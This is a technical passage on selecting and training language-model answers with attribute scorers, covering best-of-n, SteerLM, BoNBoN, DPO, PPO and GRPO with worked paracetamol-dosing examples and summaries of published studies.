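Best-of-n generates and scores n answers and returns one. If the scorer is a reward model or a probe, generation usually takes most of the computing time, because the policy produces tokens one at a time while the scorer processes a finished answer in a single pass. Scoring can also take substantial computing time if a judge writes out its verdicts.

Sampling in parallel shortens the wait, but the batch finishes only when its longest answer does, and on a busy server some samples have to queue. With a fixed n, the model also generates as many samples for a prompt where the second was excellent as for one where all of them were poor.

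Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, choose n for each prompt by sampling in at most two batches. After the first batch, they estimate how much a second would help. If the best answer so far is at percentile $u$, then $m$ more samples raise the expected percentile by

$$\mathrm{EI}(u, m) = \frac{m}{m+1} - u + \frac{u^{m+1}}{m+1}$$

The expected gain from ten more samples is 0.41 if the best answer so far is at the median, 0.038 if it is at the 90th percentile, and 0.0005 if it is at the 99th. The method draws a second batch when this gain exceeds a set penalty for the extra answers and waiting time. It predicts the waiting time from the first batch, so it is less likely to draw a second when the server is slow.

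The formula uses percentiles because raw scores are not comparable across prompts. The method's main difficulty is estimating these percentiles, because a few answers to a new prompt are not enough to determine the full score distribution. Jacobson and colleagues estimate the percentile from the first batch of answers, then correct the estimate with a model fitted to other prompts.

The method was tested by simulation, using stored scores for 960 answers to each prompt and 24 combinations of policy, reward model and prompt set. With no penalty for waiting time, it matched best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer samples. The reduction would have been 25.0% if the method had known the true score distribution. Sampling one answer at a time and stopping at the ideal moment would need about 20 samples on average, but the user would have to wait for each in turn.

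When waiting time is also penalised, the savings depend on how the server handles batches. They were between 0% and 0.5% when the server could generate a whole batch in parallel, because a second batch then doubles the wait. They reached 28.2% when waiting was heavily penalised and latency grew in proportion to batch size. All these figures depend on the assumption that answers with equal reward-model scores are equally good.

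*Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2026) also found modest savings. In three of its settings, the adaptive method averaged between 7.1 and 7.9 samples, 1% to 11% fewer than always drawing eight. Best-of-3 and best-of-5 often did worse than a single sample. Choosing at random would match a single sample on average, so unless the difference was due to chance, the selector tended to favour wrong answers, a problem that an adaptive n cannot fix.

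### Selection can only return what the policy writes

Best-of-n only returns answers that the policy sampled, as Wahi notes, so no scorer can correct the dose in the crisp answer or add the missing warnings to the short one.

If the policy writes a certain kind of answer with probability $p$, at least one of n samples is of that kind with probability $1 - (1-p)^n$. Suppose that one in 50 of its answers about paracetamol gives the right dose, the 24-hour limit and all the warnings in plain words. Four samples include such an answer 8% of the time, 16 samples 28% of the time, and 64 samples 73% of the time. Even a perfect scorer cannot select such an answer more often than the samples include one. A developer who needs one every time would do better to change the prompt or train the policy.

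The same formula gives an upper limit on how often best-of-n returns an answer with some dangerous fault. Even if the scorer always ranks such answers first, best-of-n can return one only when at least one of the n samples has the fault.

Selection also needs variety among the samples. Four near-identical answers leave the scorer nothing to choose between, and the extra compute buys almost nothing.

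### Ranking answers to the same prompt

Best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, so a scorer's calibration across prompts doesn't matter. Agreement with human ratings across a whole dataset is therefore a misleading test, because it can be high when the scores mostly reflect which prompts tend to get good answers, even if the scorer is poor at choosing between two answers to the same prompt.

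*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this with 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four candidate answers from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with the dataset's reference scores. The overall correlation was 0.47, which many developers would accept. Among answers to the same prompt, it was only 0.27, because about three quarters of the variance in GPT-5's scores, and even more of the variance in the reference scores, came from differences between prompts.

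To see what this means for selection, Landesberg calculated how much of the possible gain GPT-5 achieved:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of chosen answer} - \text{quality of random answer}}{\text{quality of best answer} - \text{quality of random answer}}$$

Recovery was 21.0%, and GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. A simple model predicts a similar recovery of 27%. It assumes that the two sets of scores are jointly normal within each prompt, in which case recovery equals their within-prompt correlation for any n. Real scores may not follow this pattern at the extremes, which is where the selected answers' scores tend to fall when n is large.

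Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and it gave two answers to the same prompt identical scores in about two thirds of comparisons. Landesberg gives an example in which four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the choice between them is random, and the average quality of the chosen answer is about 0.74 instead of 0.90.

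When GPT-5 compared two answers directly instead of scoring each one separately, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% on 7,000 pairs, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. On the pairs that its separate scores had tied but the reference scores had not, GPT-5 nearly always picked one answer, and it was right 78.5% of the time. The 7,000 pairs included 500 easy ones in which one answer was deliberately bad, which raises both recovery figures. The improvement was less consistent when Landesberg tested best-of-4 with a limited number of comparisons.

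Choosing from a larger set is harder for the judge, too. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on the work of AI research agents. Judges were less accurate when they had to pick a verified run from a group with four to seven faulty alternatives than when they compared it with just one. The drop in accuracy was smaller when they scored only the agents' final reports. If a judge prefers the verified run to each alternative 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it prefers that run to all seven only 48% of the time. Most reward-model benchmarks report accuracy on pairs, which can therefore overstate how well a scorer selects from a larger set.

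### Accuracy is enough for best-of-n but not for reinforcement learning

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define a scorer's accuracy as the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the same order as the gold score. They prove that a perfectly accurate scorer is always optimal for best-of-n, because it ranks the best answer first whichever n answers the policy produces. The sizes of the gaps between its scores make no difference.

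The gaps between scores matter in reinforcement learning. Suppose an accuracy scorer gave the four paracetamol answers scores of 3.03, 3.02, 3.01 and 3.00, in the correct order. Best-of-n would return the same answer as before. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, however, strengthens or weakens each answer according to how far its score is from the average, so these tiny differences would hardly change the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance of the scores raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten.

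Multiplying all the scores by a constant would fix this example, so Razin and colleagues put their scorers on a common scale before comparing them. The problem remains when a scorer gives nearly the same score to the answers the policy often writes and separates only those it almost never writes. Since this depends on the policy, a scorer that works well for training one model can work badly for another. Razin and colleagues also prove that, for a simplified policy, training with a perfectly accurate scorer can raise the gold score arbitrarily more slowly than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate scorer in that proof gives a very high score to one good answer.

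Their experiments show a milder version of the same effect. They used ArmoRM as the gold score and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on several proxies. One proxy ranked every pair correctly but compressed the differences between scores. The gold score rose more slowly with this proxy than with reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. The less accurate models may not keep this advantage, because with longer training the gold score levels off sooner under them and can fall.

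With an attribute scorer, "optimal" means optimal for that attribute only. A more accurate clarity scorer would only pick the crisp paracetamol answer more reliably.

### Gains judged by people

One of the early systems to combine an overall preference score with scores for specific qualities was Sparrow, a chatbot from DeepMind. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, trained one reward model on people's choices between replies and another on their judgements of whether the chatbot had broken particular rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". For each turn, Sparrow generated eight replies, four from memory and four using web search results. It returned the one with the highest value of

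$$R = \sigma\big(r - \bar{r}\big)\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i\right)^{1/m}$$

$r$ is the reply's preference score, $\bar{r}$ is the average preference score on a validation set, and $p_i$ is the estimated probability that Sparrow followed rule $i$ in the conversation. The first factor rises from 0 to 1 as the preference score improves, and the second is the geometric mean of the rule scores. A reply therefore needs to do reasonably well on both preference and rules to score highly overall.

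The geometric mean penalises a reply only slightly for breaking one rule. Sparrow's training used 23 rules. If a reply scores 0.98 on 22 of them and 0.1 on the last, the mean is 0.89, about 9% below that of a fully compliant reply. If its preference score is also one point above average, its combined score is 0.65, which beats the 0.49 of a compliant reply with an average preference score.

Glaese and colleagues tested the system on 200 conversation openings, half from a public set of questions and half from earlier conversations with annotators. Raters compared each version's reply with replies from two untrained baselines, one that always searched the web and one that never did. Raters consistently preferred the system more often when it chose among eight replies, whether the underlying model was only prompted, fine-tuned on good conversations, or trained by reinforcement learning.

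In a separate test, people tried to make the chatbot break a given rule. Reinforcement learning combined with selection among eight replies gave the best overall results on preference and rule-following. The full Sparrow system broke the targeted rule in 8% of these conversations, but training also reduced rule-breaking, so that figure doesn't show the effect of selection alone. The system did not improve on the rule against medical advice. Glaese and colleagues suspect that this was partly because it often found convincing search results to support its advice.

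A more recent trial selects for writing quality alone. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained their scorer on 1,000 of 1,282 paragraphs that language models wrote and professional writers then edited. Each paragraph had a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The two versions mostly share their content, so the scorer has to learn from differences in the writing. The best scorer, a relatively small model called ModernBERT-Large, learned both to predict the scores and to tell which version was better.

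To test selection, Chakrabarty and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B write 100 short pieces of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Versions of the same models fine-tuned for editing then produced 20 edits of each draft, and the researchers discarded edits that scored lower than the draft. For each piece, three of nine professional writers ranked the draft, a random remaining edit and the highest-scoring edit. The writers were not limited to judging a single attribute.

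| Text | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| First draft | 2.26 |
| Random edit | 2.09 |
| Highest-scoring edit | 1.58 |

The random-edit baseline separates the benefit of editing from the benefit of choosing. Editing improved the average rank by 0.17, and choosing the best edit improved it by a further 0.51. The benefit of choosing may be larger than this, because the random edit came from a set that already excluded low-scoring edits.

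The writers agreed with the scorer on 66% of all pairs of texts, and on 72.2% of pairs whose scores differed by more than one point. Individual writers agreed with the scorer 80% of the time when the gap exceeded three points, but only 55% of the time when it was half a point or less, which is barely better than chance. It therefore hardly matters which of the top two edits the system returns if their scores differ by a few tenths of a point.

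This is good evidence that selecting by a learned score can produce writing that experts prefer, at least for short pieces like these. It may not carry over to everyday chatbot answers, since the same scorer agreed with ordinary Chatbot Arena users on only 51.0% of the pairs they labelled. The writers also ranked overall quality without checking facts, so the test doesn't show whether the chosen edits kept the marketing copy's claims accurate.

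### Gains judged by models and reference labels

Automatic evaluation allows larger tests, but the result depends on the labels. *LexReward* includes an element scorer, which rates how well an answer covers the relevant facts and laws. Selecting answers with this scorer raised the average result on a set of legal tasks from 49.6 to 66.3, though a general reward model reached 68.0. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes that detect invented facts, both for training and for selecting among sampled answers.

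Few trials select by one attribute and then measure another. *RGDT-Bench* (2026) does this for decisions that follow written rules, where an answer needs both the right decision and a complete justification. Its scorer, Warrant-RM, is trained on labels for the justifications. The evaluation selects from 2 to 16 answers and measures both how complete the justification is and how accurate the decision is.

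On prompts where the samples differed in completeness, Warrant-RM chose answers with more complete justifications than the other scorers did at every n. On prompts where they differed in accuracy, it also led on accuracy from n = 3 upwards, so selecting for good justifications didn't lead to fewer correct decisions. However, the larger of its leads in completeness over a scorer trained on full responses was only 1.99 percentage points, which could be chance. The gains are also larger than a user would see, because the test excluded the many prompts where every sample is equally good or bad.

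Length is the other off-target attribute that has been measured directly. On dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, Gui and colleagues found that best-of-8 achieved a high win rate with little change in average length. Several training methods achieved a similar win rate but changed the length more.

Neither result shows that off-target attributes are safe in general. The effect on an off-target attribute depends on how it varies with the selected score among the policy's answers to the same prompt. If the two are jointly normal, the average change in the off-target attribute is their correlation multiplied by the score gain in the earlier table. For example, if clarity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.3 among a policy's medical answers, choosing the clearest of 16 would lower accuracy by about half a standard deviation, while a correlation of +0.3 would raise it by the same amount.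 A developer can estimate the correlation before deployment by having people rate both attributes on several sampled answers to each of a few hundred prompts.

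## Training a model on attribute scores

Best-of-n generates n answers for each question. Training instead uses the scores beforehand to change the policy's weights, so that a single sampled answer tends to score well. Of the four main training methods, three learn mainly from answers that already have scores. The fourth, reinforcement learning, has the policy write new answers throughout training.

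### The objective and its solution

A policy trained only to raise a score could end up giving every question the same kind of high-scoring answer. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original policy $\pi_0$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[s(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)$$

Here $s$ is the attribute score, and $\beta$ sets how many points of score the policy must gain to justify each nat of KL divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which the scorer is accurate, and it preserves some variety in its answers.

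The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{s(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. For the four paracetamol answers, each with an original probability of one quarter, the formula gives these results:

| Answer | Clarity, β = 1 | Accuracy, β = 1 | Accuracy, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
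| Crisp | 52% | 2% | 0% |
| Short | 39% | 30% | 3% |
| Dense | 3% | 61% | 97% |
| Muddled | 6% | 7% | 0% |

Training on the clarity score makes the overdose answer the most common one. A smaller $\beta$ concentrates the policy on the top-scoring answer, and halving $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling every score.

For a real language model, $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. Reinforcement learning approaches the solution in many small steps instead. The other methods either rearrange the formula so that $Z(x)$ disappears or aim at a different target.

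### Fine-tuning on answers labelled with their scores

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example answers, good or bad. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, show the model each answer's attribute values before the answer itself, so that it learns what kind of answer goes with which values. The method has four steps:

1. Train a language model to read a prompt and an answer and write out seven attribute values from 0 to 9, including quality, helpfulness, humour and toxicity. The labels come from human ratings.
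2. Use this model to label all the training data, including datasets without attribute ratings.
3. Fine-tune the policy to write each answer $y$ when given the prompt $x$ and the values $v$, by minimising $-\log \pi(y \mid x, v)$.
4. Ask the policy for answers with a quality of 9, label what it writes with the model from step 1, and fine-tune the policy again on the result.

To get a good answer, the developer then asks for a quality and helpfulness of 9 and sets the other values to 0. Labels make bad examples useful. An accuracy label of 1 on the crisp paracetamol answer would show the policy what an inaccurate answer looks like, whereas training on the same answer without the label would teach the policy to write that way.

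Dong and colleagues tested the method on 80 prompts, with GPT-4 scoring each model's answers relative to ChatGPT-3.5's. Fine-tuning without attribute values reached 79.7% of ChatGPT's score. Adding the human ratings to the same data raised this to 96.2%, and the complete method reached 104.2%. Of that last 8-point gain, 4.6 points came from replacing the human ratings with predicted ones, probably because the predictions smooth out differences between raters. The second round of fine-tuning added only 0.5 points.

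GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, and SteerLM's were about 60% longer than ChatGPT's. Twelve human volunteers also preferred SteerLM, with an estimated win rate of 59% against ChatGPT, but the confidence intervals of the two models' ratings overlapped. The effect of the labels is clearer than the comparison with ChatGPT, because it was measured using the same model and data with and without the labels.

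Users can change the values for each request, but their control is approximate. On 100 prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers, raising the toxicity setting from 0 to 9 increased average measured toxicity only from 0.063 to 0.104, out of a maximum of 1. With humour set to 6 or below, the model answered a request for a joke by saying it didn't know any.

### Imitating the best of n answers

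A policy can learn to imitate the distribution of answers that best-of-n produces. In their version of this, BoNBoN, Gui and colleagues sample eight answers to each prompt, rank them with a scorer, and keep the best ($y_b$) and the worst ($y_w$).

In theory, fine-tuning the policy on the best answers alone converges to best-of-n. In the reported experiments, however, the fine-tuned policy barely improved on the original because it learned nothing from the rejected answers.

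BoNBoN therefore adds a term that compares the two answers. Best-of-n favours the best answer over the worst more strongly than the original policy does. Averaged over many samples, the logarithm of this extra preference is

$$g_n = (n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k}$$

For n = 8 this is about 18.1. The training loss pulls the policy towards that gap while keeping the best answer probable:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha \log \pi(y_b \mid x) + (1-\alpha)\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_b \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_0(y_b \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - g_n\right)^2$$

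The second term alone isn't enough, because it constrains only the ratio of the two probabilities. A policy can reach the right ratio by making both answers less likely, as long as the worst answer's probability falls further. The lost probability goes to other answers, which Gui and colleagues found tended to be very long. They set $\alpha$ to 0.005, which made the two terms contribute about equally.

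With a single sample per question, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with BoNBoN beat the original model about 85% of the time, while exact best-of-8 sampling would win 89% of the time. Average answer length changed little, whereas competing methods with similar win rates nearly doubled it in some settings. However, the same reward model ranked the training answers and determined the wins, so these are gains in the proxy score.

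### Preference optimisation on ranked pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also learns from pairs of answers, but it starts from the KL-penalised objective. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula for the best policy to express the score in terms of the policy:

$$s(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy being trained and the original one:

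$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Training needs no separate KL penalty because the loss already includes the original policy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit.

Suppose the pair is the short paracetamol answer, which scored higher on accuracy, and the crisp answer. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the short answer and cuts the probability of the crisp answer to a tenth of what it was, then with $\beta$ = 0.1 the expression in brackets is 0.30 and the loss is still 0.55. A small $\beta$ therefore allows large changes before the loss levels off. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers the probability of the rejected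 one, and it is weighted more heavily when the policy still ranks them wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

DPO usually learns from human choices, but an attribute scorer can produce the pairs by scoring several answers to each prompt. The pairs record which answer scored higher, but not by how much. The short answer beats the crisp one on accuracy by 2.8 points and the dense answer beats the short one by 0.7, but both pairs get the same label. Like BoNBoN's second term, DPO can also make the better answer less likely along with the worse one. Because the pairs are fixed, they don't cover new mistakes that the policy starts to make during training.

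### Reinforcement learning with PPO and GRPO

In reinforcement learning, the policy's own current answers are the training data. The scorer rates each one, and the usual reward subtracts the KL penalty from the score:

$$R(x,y) = s(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The main difficulty is working out which tokens raised or lowered the reward, because the policy gets only one score at the end of an answer that may contain hundreds of tokens. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. If the prediction drops after the policy writes "up to ten", those tokens get a negative advantage, which means they were worse than expected. PPO then makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

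PPO also limits how far each round can move the policy. Let $\rho_t$ be the new probability of token $t$ divided by its probability when the policy sampled the answer, and let $A_t$ be its advantage. PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

With $\epsilon$ = 0.2, a good token gains nothing from becoming more than 1.2 times as probable within one round.

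Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the clipping but drops the value model, which saves memory and computation. It works as follows:

1. Sample a group of answers to the same prompt and score each one.
2. Subtract the group's average score from each answer's score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
3. Give every token in the answer that advantage and update the policy with the clipped objective and a KL penalty.
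4. Repeat with new answers from the updated policy.

The four paracetamol answers would get these advantages:

| Answer | Trained on clarity | Trained on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Crisp | 1.10 | −1.43 |
| Short | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Dense | −1.26 | 1.17 |
| Muddled | −0.69 | −0.39 |

When clarity is the reward, GRPO discourages the most accurate answer more than any other. It also applies the same advantage to every part of an answer, so in the crisp answer it encourages "up to ten" as much as the correct tablet size.

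Dividing by the standard deviation makes the scale of the scores irrelevant. Scores of 3.03, 3.02, 3.01 and 3.00 give advantages from 1.34 to −1.34, about the same as scores spread over three points. This helps when a scorer is accurate but gives scores that are close together, because the model would otherwise learn slowly from them. But if those differences of a hundredth are noise, GRPO amplifies them just as much.

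### Separate scorers compared with one preference score

An early test of reinforcement learning on attribute scores came from Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Their policy, T5-large, answered questions from supplied passages. Annotators marked errors in its answers, and three scorers learned from the marks. One checked each part of a sentence for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, another checked each sentence for factual errors, and the third rated the completeness of the whole answer. PPO then trained the policy on a reward for each token:

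$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3} w_k R_k(t) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

$R_k(t)$ is the output of scorer $k$ if token $t$ ends a segment that the scorer rates, and zero otherwise. A false sentence therefore receives its penalty where it occurs.

For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained another policy on a single score learned from people's overall preferences. On 200 test questions, annotators preferred the policy trained with three scorers 30.5% of the time and the single-score policy 24.5% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. A gap at least as large as this one, 61 wins to 49 losses, would arise by chance about 30% of the time. The evidence on individual attributes is stronger. The policy trained with three scorers won 19.5% of comparisons on completeness and lost 9.5%, and it made fewer factual errors. The single-score policy made more errors of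 relevance, repetition or coherence than it had before training.

Some of the advantage may come from the quality of the scorers. The completeness scorer ranked 70.9% of pairs correctly, while the overall preference scorer ranked 57.2% correctly, not much better than guessing. The two setups also differ in the number of scorers and in where the rewards are applied.

A separate experiment on toxicity varied only the placement of the reward, using the same scorer to rate either the finished text or the change in toxicity after each sentence. Rewards after each sentence lowered the average worst-case toxicity from 0.192 to 0.081, while a single reward at the end lowered it to 0.130. The text was also slightly more fluent with sentence-level rewards. Rewards that show where the text went wrong can therefore help even with a single attribute.

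Wu and colleagues then varied the weight on relevance and kept the other two weights fixed. The scorers rated the resulting policies as follows:

| Relevance weight | Parts free of relevance errors | Sentences free of factual errors | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 |

Lowering the weight from 0.4 to 0.2 made the average answer 46% longer. With a high weight, the policy answered the question directly and drew less on the passages, which led to more factual errors. Wu and colleagues read 30 examples and found this pattern in 24.

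Removing a scorer altogether had larger effects. Without the relevance scorer, the policy copied long stretches from the passages, and its completeness score rose from 0.27 to 0.74. Without the factuality scorer, training on the other two lowered the share of sentences rated free of factual errors from 73.5% before reinforcement learning to 64.0%.

### Expert ratings of a tutoring model

In education, *EduAlign* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained one scorer to rate answers from 0 to 5 on helpfulness, personalisation and creativity. GPT-5 wrote and scored 12,390 of the 27,390 training examples, and the rest were low-quality answers with scores attached. On 500 held-out examples, the scorer's ratings correlated with expert ratings of the three attributes at 0.76, 0.84 and 0.89.

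Song and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 models both with ordinary GRPO on a combined score and with their own variant of GRPO. The variant gives more credit for improving whichever attribute is furthest from the maximum score. Early in training, creativity averaged about 2.75 and helpfulness about 4.06, so a small rise in creativity earned roughly 2.4 times as much credit as the same rise in helpfulness. The variant also gives less credit to answers that improve one attribute at the expense of another.

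Experts rated the answers to 200 questions without knowing which model had written them. These are the averages for the 7B model:

| Policy | Helpfulness | Personalisation | Creativity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.58 | 3.60 | 3.12 | 3.77 |
| GRPO | 4.73 | 4.26 | 3.95 | 4.31 |
| EduAlign | 4.79 | 4.32 | 4.09 | 4.40 |

All three attributes improved, especially the two that started lowest. Ordinary GRPO produced 0.55 points of the average gain, and the special weighting added 0.09, which may be noise. The large gain is good evidence that training on learned attribute scores can produce changes that experts notice. However, the experts were researchers and doctoral students who rated text only on the attributes in the reward, so the study doesn't show whether pupils learned more.

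### Legal scorers used for both selection and training

*LexReward* is one of the few studies that use the same scorers for selection and training. It has one scorer for each of three attributes of Chinese legal answers. The style scorer measures how closely the language resembles real court judgments. The element scorer checks whether the answer covers the right people, facts, statutes and decisions. The chain scorer checks whether the reasoning steps are correct, complete, in order and free of repetition.

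Each scorer started as a rubric. Style was measured with fixed formulas, for example by comparing sentence lengths and legal terms with those in real court judgments. DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded the four parts of Element from 0 to 1, and Chain was scored using a mix of rules and model judgments. Five language models then answered each training question, the answers were scored with the rubrics, and pairs with different scores were used to train three Bradley–Terry reward models.

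The selection test for Element and Chain took one answer from each of the five models and returned the highest-scoring answer. The table compares the results with the five models' average and with selection by Skywork-Qwen, a general reward model.

| Attribute | Average of five | Attribute scorer | General scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element | 49.63 | 66.32 | 68.04 |
| Chain | 45.41 | 50.46 | 50.19 |

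The Element scorer did better than the rubric used to label its training data, which reached 60.27. Rubrics often give several answers the same score, while the learned scorer can still separate them. But the general scorer did better still on Element, so this test gives little support for a specialised scorer. The candidates came from different models, so some of the gain may also come from recognising the stronger models' answers. The Style test was to pick a real court text over a generated one. The attribute scorer was right 81.75% of the time, compared with 78.5% for the general scorer.

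The researchers started from Qwen3-8B, which was not one of the five models. For each attribute, they fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring answers to 1,000 questions and then applied GRPO on another 1,000. They ran GRPO once with the learned scorer and once with a simpler reward. The simpler reward was based on a check of the final answer for Element and Chain, and on word overlap with a reference text for Style. They also trained a separate model on the ranked pairs with DPO.

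| Attribute | Original | DPO | Fine-tuned | GRPO, simple reward | GRPO, learned scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style (out of 10) | 3.08 | 5.21 | 7.32 | 8.43 | 8.54 |
| Element | 57.78 | 58.13 | 60.62 | 60.86 | 66.66 |
| Chain | 53.55 | 54.47 | 55.99 | 55.29 | 56.40 |

The Element result is the most convincing. GRPO with the learned scorer raised the fine-tuned model's average by 6.04 points, compared with only 0.24 when the reward covered just the final answer. All five tasks in the average improved. They are graded against known statutes, charges, sentences and amounts, so the measured gain doesn't depend on the scorer's ratings.

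GRPO added 0.41 points on Chain, which could easily be noise, and the score for identifying the legal dispute fell slightly. Most of the Style gain came before GRPO, from fine-tuning on high-scoring answers. Half of the Style measure compares features of the text with real judgments, much as the Style rubric does, so part of the Style gain was close to guaranteed.

DPO's results in the table are weak, but the comparison with GRPO is unequal. GRPO started from the fine-tuned model, while DPO started from the original one. DPO also learned from other models' answers, and Gui and colleagues found that pairs sampled from the policy itself worked much better than pairs from an existing dataset.

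Each column after the first covers three policies, each trained and tested on a single attribute. The results therefore don't show whether the policy trained on Element kept its style, or whether one policy could have made all three gains.

Selection and training scored almost the same on Element (66.32 and 66.66), although the trained policy writes only one answer per question. On Chain, the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 53.55, higher than the best selection from the five other models. A better set of candidates would have helped more there than a better scorer.

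### Hallucination probes as the reward

*Features as Rewards* reports that its method made Gemma-3-12B-IT 58% less likely to hallucinate in long factual answers. That figure covers a whole system, of which the trained policy is one part. The system works as follows:

1. One probe on the model's internal vectors finds each checkable claim in an answer, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false.
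2. If the probability is high, the policy receives a separate prompt asking it to keep, retract or correct the claim.
3. Two more probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, estimate whether the reply fixes the problem. In training, the reward is this estimate multiplied by ratings of whether the reply is legible and on topic.
4. In use, the policy writes 32 replies. The system takes the most common type of action, picks the reply of that type with the highest score, and inserts it into the answer before the policy continues.

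Of the 58-point reduction, 35 points came from inserting corrections while the policy was still writing, which led it to make fewer false claims later in the answer. Another 13 came from corrections that fixed the claims they addressed. Only 10 came from the policy itself hallucinating less. With the same probes and inserted corrections, the original model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% without any training.

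The 10 points are a side effect, because training rewarded the model for handling a flagged claim well, not directly for avoiding false claims. They don't seem to come from making fewer claims, since without inserted corrections the trained policy made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the trained policy's answers 50.9% of the time. Most benchmark scores hardly changed, although the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

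Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search provided the labels for the probes and also counted the hallucinations at the end. The researchers checked its outputs by hand, but any systematic errors they missed would affect both the probes and the final count. The probes caught only 56% of the trained policy's hallucinations, and the policy mishandled 42% of the ones they caught.

The strongest argument for probes here is their low cost. Scoring the first 300 training steps with probes cost about $3,800, while the researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search as the reward would have cost about $344,000.

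### Choosing between selection and training

Selection takes less compute than training for occasional use, but more for heavy use. In EduAlign, each GRPO run sampled 1,024 answers in each of 40 rounds, for a total of 40,960. Best-of-8 selection generates seven extra answers per question, so it exceeds that total after about 5,900 questions. Updating the weights and repeating failed runs add to the compute used in training, but a busy service would soon save more than that. A trained policy can also answer without a scorer.

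Training can change the policy much more than best-of-n, which makes an answer at most n times as likely as before. Training has no such limit. Suppose again that one paracetamol answer in 50 is correct, complete and plainly worded, and that it scores two points above all the others. Best-of-4 would return such an answer at most 8% of the time, while the ideal policy for the KL-penalised objective with $\beta$ = 0.5 would produce one 53% of the time. However, reinforcement learning has to sample such an answer before it can reinforce it, and a group of eight samples contains one only about 15% of the time.

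If the scorer overrates a rare kind of bad answer, training can make the policy give that kind of answer routinely. Training also changes the policy's answers to questions the scorer never saw, for better or worse, while selection only chooses among the answers it ranks.

Selection is easier to undo than training. A developer can switch it off, replace the scorer or change n, the number of candidate answers, for a single question. To undo training, the developer has to go back to saved weights, which also discards anything else the policy has learned since. Low-rank adapters make this easier, because they are small sets of extra weights that a developer trains on top of a frozen model and can later remove. *LexReward* used them for all its policies.

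In *From Measurement to Expertise*, Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025) trained four such adapters, each for a different level and kind of empathy, so that a conversation about a distressing situation could use different weights from one about a writing task. Their results provide little evidence about training on scores, because the adapters learned from dialogues that GPT-4o had rewritten and the empathy scorers only evaluated the outcome. The general scorer's ratings correlated with users' ratings at just 0.43.

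## Combining several attribute scores into one

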